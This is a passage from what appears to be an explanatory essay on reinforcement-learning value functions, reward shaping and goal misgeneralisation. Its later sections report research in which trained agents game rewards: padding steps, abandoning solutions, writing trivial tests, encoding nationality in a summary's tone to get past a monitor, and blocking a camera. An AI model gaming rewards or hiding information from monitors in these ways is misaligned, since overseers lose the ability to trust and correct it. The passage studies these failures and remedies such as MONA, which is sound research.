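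When the system can gather new experience, pessimism is harder to justify because it keeps the farmer from ever trying five bags. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) tests the effect of pessimism in soft actor-critic, a widely used method that normally takes the lower of two estimates. With small Action networks, taking the lower estimate made the values too low. Using the average or even the higher estimate raised the values and often improved performance.

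*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) had already gone further with large critics by dropping the rule of using the lower of two value estimates and relying on regularisation to keep the critic stable. Its method explores using a deliberately high estimate of each action's value, so the agent tries actions that the critic overrates, and the results correct the estimates.

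## What happens when the world or the utility changes after learning?

A value function can be accurate when the critic learns it and become inaccurate later, even if the training was sound. Suppose the farmer's critic has learned that a mature orchard is worth 30. A disease then cuts each harvest from 3 to 1. A mature orchard is now worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so waiting for young trees to mature is worth 9, and the farmer should fell them for 10 instead. But the critic will still output 30 until she retrains it.

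One-step updating corrects the estimate slowly. The first sweep gives 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, and each later sweep removes another tenth of the remaining error.

| Sweeps since the disease | Estimate of J(mature) | Value of waiting | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 27 | wait |
| 1 | 28 | 25.2 | wait |
| 10 | 16.97 | 15.28 | wait |
| 20 | 12.43 | 11.19 | wait |
| 27 | 11.16 | 10.05 | wait |
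| 28 | 11.05 | 9.94 | fell |

The choice changes after 28 sweeps, although the critic needed only five to learn to wait. Waiting looks better whenever the estimate for the mature orchard is above 10/0.9, or about 11.1. The estimate passed that level early as it rose from 0 towards 30, but passes it only near the end as it falls from 30 towards 10. A new critic starting from zero would do better than the experienced one, because its estimate would rise towards 10 and never reach 11.1.

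If the farmer learns only from her own harvests, 28 sweeps take 28 years. With a step size of 0.1 instead of full updates, she would need 288 harvests.

The delay does little harm in this example, since each young orchard she keeps by mistake loses her only 1. If the disease destroyed the whole crop, the same mistake would lose her 10, but the choice would change after 10 sweeps. The change is also hard to notice, because when the disease arrives, the value error is 20 but the Bellman error is only 2. A farmer whose harvests already vary from year to year could easily attribute a Bellman error of 2 to bad weather.

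### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts on an out-of-date value. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create this aversion by making the animal ill after it eats.

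In the test that followed, the lever produced nothing, so the rats never had the experience of pressing it and receiving a food they disliked. The rats with an aversion to the earned food still pressed less than the others, so they must have combined their knowledge that the lever produced this food with their separate knowledge that the food was now bad.

More training can remove this flexibility. In a 1982 experiment, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After he devalued the food, the first group pressed less, but the second group pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call behaviour a habit when it doesn't depend on the current value of its outcome.

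*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a 2011 modelling paper, cites a long series of replications in animals, but there are exceptions. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) tested rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training and found them sensitive to devaluation only after 8 days. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

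### Stored values and recomputed values

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain these results with two ways of estimating value. A cache stores one number for each action, as an action-dependent critic does. Tree search stores what each action leads to and calculates the value when the animal needs it. In their version of the task, the rat presses the lever, a pellet drops into a food tray, and the rat goes to the tray and eats.

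Suppose the pellet is worth 1 and then becomes worthless. Tree search follows the steps from lever to pellet to eating, reaches a value of 0, and so assigns 0 to pressing. The cache still holds 1 for pressing. Even if the rat knows that the food is disgusting, the stored number changes only when the rat presses the lever again and experiences what follows. The farmer's critic has the same weakness, because its estimate would not change if the farmer read about the disease in a newspaper.

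Secondary reinforcers can also keep their value after the food they were paired with loses its own. Daw and colleagues cite evidence that animals will learn a new response to get a signal that used to accompany food, even after an experimenter has devalued the food.

A brain might still use cached values because tree search and caching are reliable in different conditions. With tree search, one new observation can change the value of every action that leads to the observed state, whereas bootstrapping carries the change back one step at a time. Tree search therefore does better when experience is scarce. But each step of a search adds some computational error that more experience doesn't remove, while reading a cached value adds almost none.

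Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates the uncertainty of both the tree-search value and the cached value, and uses the more certain one. In their simulations, tree search controlled lever pressing early in training and the cache controlled it later. Tree search kept control of going to the food tray, which is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever. It also kept control of the lever when the task had two actions and two foods, because the same amount of experience then had to cover more possibilities.

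The rats behaved in much the same way. Even after long training, they stayed sensitive to devaluation when there were two actions and two foods. Their visits to the food tray also stayed sensitive, but in the main experiment this was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled several groups. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, an area deep in the brain, stayed sensitive even when overtrained, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex were insensitive even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce this overall pattern, not the exact rates of pressing.

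### Why overtraining is harder to show in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of overtraining in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. Some trained for one day and others for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

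Other laboratories have struggled to repeat this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Longer practice did not make participants more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

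Two later groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found that training length had no effect in Tricomi's task. Most of their participants ignored the devaluation even after one day, so both groups suggested that the task creates habits almost immediately. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the food. Someone who is full can reasonably keep earning snacks to eat later.

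To test this, they replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. The 107 students pressed for that outcome much less after either one or three days of training, with no significant difference between the groups. More students adjusted clearly after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the reverse of what habit formation predicts. Those who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. That correlation was modest (0.32), so weak devaluation probably explains only part of the difference between people.

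Time pressure may reveal habits that people otherwise override. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants switched between two sets of learned responses. With more practice on one set, they were more likely to use it by mistake when they answered within about half a second to a second. The effect largely disappeared when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. This fits the idea that people can work out a better answer given time. But the experiment measured practised responses, not stored values, so it doesn't show that a cache like the one in Daw's model produced the mistakes. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used a different test, which weakens the link between an action and its reward, and did not detect habits after three days of training.

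These failures weaken the case that overtraining makes people switch from tree search to stored values. An artificial critic still goes out of date, because its designer built it to store values.

### Storing the dynamics apart from the utility

The farmer could avoid the 28 sweeps by storing separately where her policy takes her and what she earns there. For a fixed policy, the infinite series for J that Werbos uses adds up to

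J = (I − γM)⁻¹U,

where I is the identity matrix and M again holds the transition probabilities (many papers write P instead of M). The inverse matrix depends on the dynamics, the policy and the discount factor, but not on U. Peter Dayan introduced it to reinforcement learning in 1993 as the successor representation. Each entry is the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits discounted. These are the entries for the policy of waiting and then picking:

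| Starting from | Visits to young orchard | Visits to mature orchard | Visits to bare land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young orchard | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Mature orchard | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bare land | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The farmer expects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted harvests from a mature orchard. A young orchard gives the same harvests a year later, so its entry in the table is 9. If each harvest is worth 3, the orchards are worth 30 and 27. When the disease cuts the value of a harvest to 1, the farmer gets the new values, 10 and 9, from the same table with a single multiplication and fells the young trees immediately.

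A system can learn this table from experience without inverting a matrix. After each step, it moves the current state's row towards γ times the next state's row, with 1 added to the current state's entry. This is temporal-difference learning with visits in place of utility. The table has an entry for every pair of states, so large systems usually track a few features instead, such as tonnes of apples and litres of spray. Recomputing values for a new U is then exact only if the new U is a weighted sum of those features.

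A rat with a successor representation would pass the devaluation test, so passing doesn't prove that an animal plans by tree search. Changing the route to a reward separates the two methods better. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which suggests that they rely partly on something like stored predictions of future visits to states.

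The successor representation itself goes out of date when the dynamics change. In the earlier blight example, where each harvest carries a one-in-ten risk of losing the orchard, the expected number of discounted harvests from a mature orchard falls from 10 to about 5.3. The old table still gives a value of 30 instead of 15.8, and the farmer has to relearn its rows from experience. If she had stored M, she could change the probabilities for the mature orchard and solve the equation again, but this takes much more computation in a large problem.

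A change in U can also require a new policy. After the disease, a cider maker offers to pay the farmer 4 a year forever if she gives up one year's harvest from a mature orchard. An orchard under contract is worth 40, so a mature orchard is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 to a farmer who signs, and waiting for young trees is worth 32.4. But her old policy never signs, so the table records no visits to an orchard under contract when starting from a young one. The table would therefore give waiting a value of 9 even if the cider maker offered 400 a year.

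If she compared the actions available in a mature orchard, she would see that signing is better. She could then change the policy there, recompute the table and see that she should keep the young trees. A critic that learned J for the best policy under the old U would also need new calculations.

### When training never separates the goal from its surroundings

Even if U and the rules of a task stay the same, a critic can fail in a new situation because it could not learn from its training which of two features mattered. The best-known experiment on this failure uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level, must avoid deadly obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right.

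Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its abilities but seems to pursue a different goal, although researchers disagree about whether such agents have goals at all.

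They also tested the critic separately on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic could still predict the reward well on the training levels, since the coin was always next to the wall. It would not have learned from more training of the same kind whether the coin or the wall mattered.

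The Action network, which Langosco and colleagues call the actor, had learned something different from the critic. When they replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through, the critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Because PPO doesn't choose actions by the critic's estimates, the two networks can disagree without being corrected. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true value function.

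Another of their experiments is closer to a case of a strategic value going out of date. An agent in a maze collects keys and uses each key to open one chest, and only the chests give a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent often went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Collecting keys had been a good subgoal when keys were scarce, and the agent still pursued it when they no longer were.

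Later work has repeated the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. Most of the agent's successes were therefore probably accidents, and it may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But both remedies require the designer to know which features to separate. A designer who had noticed that the coin was always beside the wall could have varied its position from the start.

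In a 2025 paper, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. If only one level in 1,000 puts the coin somewhere else, an agent that ignores it there gives up at most a thousandth of the available reward. Training that roughly maximises the average can easily miss a loss that small. They prove that an agent can't misgeneralise in this way if training instead minimises the agent's worst shortfall on any level, provided the possible levels include some that separate the two goals. In their experiments on small grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more reliable than ordinary training, although they did not always find the right policy.

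### Critics that can no longer catch up

Langosco's agents could not learn during the test. Further training on the new levels would normally correct them, just as new harvests would eventually correct the farmer's critic. This assumes the network can still learn, which becomes less certain the longer it has trained.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder on average, so the network had become worse at learning.

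They identified several changes that accompany this loss of plasticity. Weights tend to grow large, so each correction changes the network relatively less. Many units stop responding. A common type of unit has zero output and zero derivative whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every input the network now receives, training cannot adjust the unit's incoming weights. A critic could lose a unit that distinguished good harvests from bad ones and be unable to recover it when disease makes the distinction important again.

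Dohare and colleagues also tested PPO on a simulated four-legged robot, changing the friction between its feet and the ground from time to time. Standard PPO coped with the early changes but did worse as they continued. The results measure only how well the robot walked, so they don't separate the critic's contribution to the decline from the Action network's. A critic trained by bootstrapping may well be vulnerable to such a decline even in a constant world, because its targets keep changing.

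Starting over with a new network restores the ability to learn but discards values that are still correct. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which resets a very small fraction of the least useful units at a time. It kept the image networks learning over thousands of tasks, and in the robot experiments it worked best together with a penalty on large weights. The new units still have to learn from new data, so a farmer who never looks at another harvest will keep valuing her orchard at 30.

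## Can progress on the value function safely be paid as a reward?

Bootstrapping carries utility back only one step at a time, so a designer with a rough idea of which states are promising may want to speed up learning by giving the system extra reward for reaching them. Researchers call this reward shaping. Whether it is safe depends more on the form of the extra reward than on how good the designer's idea is.

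Suppose a robot earns 10 for finishing a task and nothing before then, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the state just before the end, J is 10, because the robot can finish immediately. The designer then adds J to the reward for every step the robot spends in a state. Finishing immediately now earns 10 for the step and 10 for the task, or 20 in total. Waiting one step and then finishing earns 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Never finishing earns 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, so the best policy under the new reward is to stay next to the goal forever. This happens even though J is exactly right, because adding it at every step counts the same 10 repeatedly.

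Giving the bonus only on arrival doesn't help, because the robot can step back and arrive again. With a bonus of 10 per arrival, a robot one step away gets 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 by arriving and finishing, but 10 / (1 − 0.81), or about 53, by going back and forth.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An added reward that looked reasonable led the learner to ride in a loop, collecting it repeatedly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain how a reward for balancing could cause this. Over a long ride, it can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, and turning towards the goal risks a fall. The slides also give the example of robot soccer, where repeated rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring a goal.

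### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the form of the bonus and proved that another form avoids them. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, known as the potential. On each step from x to x′, the system receives its usual utility plus

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

It gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. The discounted total of these bonuses is

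[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last appears twice with opposite signs, so only γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀) remains after n steps. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(x₀) under any policy. Every policy's total from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The value of each action becomes Q(x,u) − Φ(x), so the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount.

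For the robot next to the goal, with Φ = J, staying put gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 a step, for a discounted total of −10. Finishing gives 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. Finishing is better by 10, the same margin as before the designer added the progress reward.

The γ in the formula is necessary. Suppose the reward is Φ(x′) − Φ(x) instead, and the potential is 100 next to the goal and 0 one step further away. The robot gains 100 by stepping in and loses 100 by stepping back out, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 90, so each round trip gives a net gain of 10.

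*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step around a loop can earn a positive bonus, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no bonus. If Φ is −10 in every state and the discount factor is 0.9, each step earns a bonus of −9 + 10 = 1, and the discounted total is 10. The robot still can't gain by looping, because every other policy earns the same total.

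In the orchard, Φ = J gives these payments for the farmer's first decision:

- waiting: 0 + 0.9 × 30 − 27 = 0
- felling: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 27 = −17

A learner that considers only this year's reward would fell the trees if it received U alone, but would wait if the bonus were added. The two numbers are the advantages of the two actions, which Dayan and Singh proposed learning instead of values. An exact potential therefore reduces a long-run problem to a one-step problem.

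A poor potential loses this benefit but doesn't change the best policy. Suppose the designer sets Φ at 5 for a mature orchard and 0 for the other two states. Waiting then gives a reward of 4.5 in the first year and felling gives 10, so the one-step learner fells the trees. A learner that adds up all future rewards still waits. Each harvest gives it 3 + 4.5 − 5 = 2.5, so a mature orchard is worth 25, and waiting is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 25 = 27, the same as without the potential. The theorem's guarantee that any Φ preserves the best policy applies only to learners that take the whole future into account.

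Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a system that learns action values with the bonus makes the same updates as one that learns from U alone but starts with every Q(x,u) equal to Φ(x). The potential works as a first guess, which experience gradually replaces. A bad potential therefore does no lasting harm, though it can waste time, as the farmer's outdated value of 30 did after the disease.

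*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. If a bonus depends on the transition and doesn't have the potential form, then some task exists in which adding it makes a worse policy look best. (Rescaling all rewards by a positive constant is still harmless.) Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 5 for felling lacks the potential form, but it would bring felling to only 15, and the farmer would still wait for 27. If timber sold for 23, the same bonus would bring felling to 28 and change her decision. A designer who doesn't yet know the dynamics can therefore rely only on the potential form, while one who knows the task can safely use some other bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

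### Where the guarantee stops

In an endless task, the leftover term γⁿΦ(xₙ) shrinks to zero. But engineers usually split training into finite runs. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the leftover term then depends on where the run ends, which depends on the policy, so the bonus no longer changes every policy's return by the same amount.

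Suppose each run stops after 10 steps, and the designer overestimates the value of the state next to the goal, giving it a potential of 30. A robot that stays there until the end is left with 0.9¹⁰ × 30, or about 10.5. This is more than the 10 it would get for finishing, so the robot loiters again.

The usual remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential of the last state of every run to zero, so that the robot loses its 30 when time runs out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects this to Wiewiora's result. Nothing follows a final state, so its action values must be zero, and a potential used in place of their starting values must be zero too.

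*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of the remedy, which removes the final potentials. In a task that gives a reward only at the goal, every run that misses the goal then has the same total, whether the robot came within a step of it or never moved. A learner that bootstraps can still use the bonuses along the way, but one that compares only the totals of whole runs learns nothing from a near miss. The paper's own method keeps the final potentials.

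Designers may also want a potential that improves during training, such as the critic itself. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential depends on both the state and time. When the learner leaves a state, the system must subtract the potential that state had on arrival, even if it has since changed. If the farmer entered the mature orchard when its potential was 20 and an update has since raised it to 30, the system subtracts 20 from her reward and adds 0.9 × 30 for the year ahead. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to take potentials from a model that interprets images and refine them throughout training. If the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal, learning may slow down, but the best policy doesn't change.

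If a bonus uses a potential that depends on the action as well as the state, the designer must remove that potential from the learned action values after training, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). One method was claimed to convert any bonus into potential form, but Behboudian and colleagues found in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. They propose shrinking the bonus to zero during training instead.

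### Rewarding the steps of a solution

A language model learning mathematics has much the same problem as the robot, because it gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and nothing before then. Many developers therefore use a process reward model, a second network that scores each step. Some train it on human judgements of whether the step is correct. Others train it on estimates of J, which they get by sampling completions of the solution, as *VinePPO* does.

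Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should be the change it makes in the chance of success, not the chance itself. Here is an invented solution that starts with a chance of 0.3:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward if the chance is the reward | Reward if the change is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
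| Finds the right formula | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Substitutes the numbers clumsily | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gives the right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Restating the question ten more times would earn another 3 under the first scheme and nothing under the second. Setlur and colleagues saw something similar when they included the chance itself in the reward. In several training runs, the model learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one printed example, it then miscalculates the number of ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people as 104,005 instead of 12,650.

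The changes in the last column add up to 0.7, which is the outcome of 1 minus the initial chance of 0.3. This is potential-based shaping without a discount. If training credited each step with its own change and all the later ones, the total would always be the final outcome minus the chance before that step, so the bonus would only repeat the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own change alone, and add this to the usual credit for the outcome. The model then gets useful feedback for a good step even in a solution that later fails. But the intermediate chances no longer cancel out, so the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

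The change in the chance of success after each step is also measured using a different model, called the prover. The trained model's own chance of success would add nothing, because standard training already compares each outcome with that model's expected outcome. The prover needs to be of medium strength, because a very weak one fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, which leaves the change close to zero.

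The paper's provers include models that write K solutions and keep the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the reward for the step is 0.42. With K = 32, the chance was already 0.97 before the step, so the reward is only 0.03. In the paper's search experiments, K = 4 worked best.

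The prover must also rank steps in broadly the same way as the model. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound grows with how sharply the prover distinguishes the model's steps, and falls when the two rank those steps in opposite ways. A step that helps the prover but makes the model less likely to succeed would wrongly receive a bonus.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on Gemma language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Using the scores to guide a search for solutions raised accuracy by more than 8 per cent compared with scoring only complete solutions. Using them as rewards to train the two smaller models raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent compared with outcome rewards alone, and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-weight prover worked best for both models, although each soon became stronger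 than the prover. Earlier automatic step scores had raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 per cent.

### When step scores add up

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the other kind of process reward, which judges whether each step is correct. They trained a process reward model on 800,000 human labels from the PRM800K dataset, then used it to train Qwen language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Standard training adds up these scores, so a step's value can grow with the number of steps after it.

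Training on this reward soon led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the designer doesn't want. The model scored well on steps where it thought about the problem, but often scored badly on steps where it tried to solve it. Training therefore shifted it from attempting solutions toward thinking about the problem, until it discussed problems without solving them.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the lowest score among the present and later steps. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so padding no longer pays. Steps that come after the worst one get no credit. In practice, they weight the scores so that the lowest one receives nearly all the weight, which leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for a model with 7 billion weights:

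| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores | about 30 at step 80, after a collapse at step 25 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training with step scores reached a given accuracy in about 30 per cent of the training steps needed with final answers. The evidence that it ends up better is weak. Nearly all of the combined method's lead in the last row comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods each scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45 and 46. The paper's average of 49.3 for step scores alone also looks too high, since the five scores behind it average 48.3, the same as for final answers alone.

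Using the minimum step score as the reward isn't safe either. At step 270 of training on step scores alone, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step from only the text so far, so it can't account for the missing solution. It detects no mistake and gives a high score. When the reward depends on the worst step, the simplest way to avoid a low reward is not to attempt a solution. Cheng and colleagues found this failure in every experiment with step scores alone. The figures in the table come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't include the decline.

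Checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure. These checks play the same part as the reward for winning in TD-Gammon, since they tie the step scores to U. They don't prevent every failure, however. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

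### Leaving the long view to an overseer

Checking final outcomes works as a remedy only if the check is hard to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, consider tasks in which an agent can use an early step to corrupt the measurement of a later one. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximise only the reward for the present step:

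immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing by using one step to set up cheating in the next. All its foresight has to come from the overseer, who must judge the action without seeing how it turned out.

The experiments compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two experiments with language models, both methods use the same rewards and differ only in whether the reward for the second step also affects the training of the first. The model is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google released in 2024.

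In the first experiment, the agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests and then writes code. It earns a reward for tests that are valid and correct, and a larger one for code that passes them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote much better code.

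In the second experiment, the agent first summarises a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

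The ordinary agent scored above that limit without alerting the monitor by learning to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score. The monitor contributed little to this result, since the results were much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

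In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the run as soon as it sees a box go in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues computed the value function J for a policy that behaves as intended and used it as the approval. An agent that planned one step ahead did the task properly, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brought it closer to the horizon at which blocking the camera earns more reward.

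They also tried to make the approval more accurate by basing it on results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval depended on whether that decision earned the reward. The cheating came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. Setlur and colleagues measure progress similarly, by letting a prover finish the solution. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the right one. In the loan task, using nationality raises the outcome reward, so the approval gets worse as it predicts that reward more accurately.

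Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks to reward multi-step cheating, and the two with language models are only two steps long. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how often such cheating arises in ordinary training. A fourth task, in which two agents could have colluded in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because the agents never settled on collusion even with ordinary training. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

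### What the overseer can't foresee

The main objection to MONA is that the agent can plan only as well as the overseer can judge. If the approval for each action equals the expected J of the next state under the best policy, the agent's policy is optimal. The agent then makes the greedy choice, with the overseer in place of the critic. If the approval comes from the value function of the overseer's own policy, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove both results and describe the second as one step of improvement over the overseer, which an agent that only imitates doesn't get. A MONA agent can therefore do better than its overseer, but MONA can't keep repeating that improvement as ordinary reinforcement learning can.

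The orchard shows how approval differs from a potential. Suppose an overseer believes that a mature orchard is worth only 5. Waiting then earns an approval of 4.5 and felling earns 10, so the agent fells the trees. The poor potential had the same numbers, but a learner that added up the later harvests still recovered the true value of 27. A MONA agent never will, because no harvest can affect how it learns to treat young trees. Singh and Yee's bound for action values also applies to approvals. With γ = 0.9, approvals that are wrong by up to 1 allow a loss of up to 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

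Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. Their example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. Overseers with the same expertise would have disapproved of it, so training with MONA would probably not have produced it. In Go that would only make the program weaker, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, experts can't tell whether a move they don't understand is a discovery or a way of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer check. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

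Several compromises are possible. Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out, so an overseer can approve actions that they could not have thought of or followed up themselves. The overseer could also consult better forecasters, for example by opening a prediction market on how well each action will turn out. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the loan task, traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

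## Which goal does a trained agent pursue?

The agent in the loan experiment was good at earning its reward, but the reward favoured decisions based on nationality. When a trained agent does something its designer dislikes, the fault may lie in the U that the designer supplied, in the J that the agent learned from it, or in how the agent turns J into behaviour.

Suppose the farmer retires and has a robot run the orchard. She wants the income from the apples, but the robot can't observe her bank account, so its U is the price of whatever weight the packing-shed scale shows. An animal's goals have similar layers, although natural selection has no goal and just favours animals that leave more offspring.

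| | Orchard robot | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Wider goal | income from the orchard | surviving offspring |
| U | price of the weight on the scale | sweetness, warmth, absence of pain |
| J | mature trees are worth more than young ones | the sound of the food cupboard is good |
| Behaviour | lets young trees grow | runs to the cupboard |

Each row can fail to match the one above it. A stone on the scale raises U but brings in no income. A new disease makes J's estimates of future U wrong until the robot relearns J. In the CoinRun experiment, the critic gave its highest estimate just before the end wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall.

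### When U is itself a proxy

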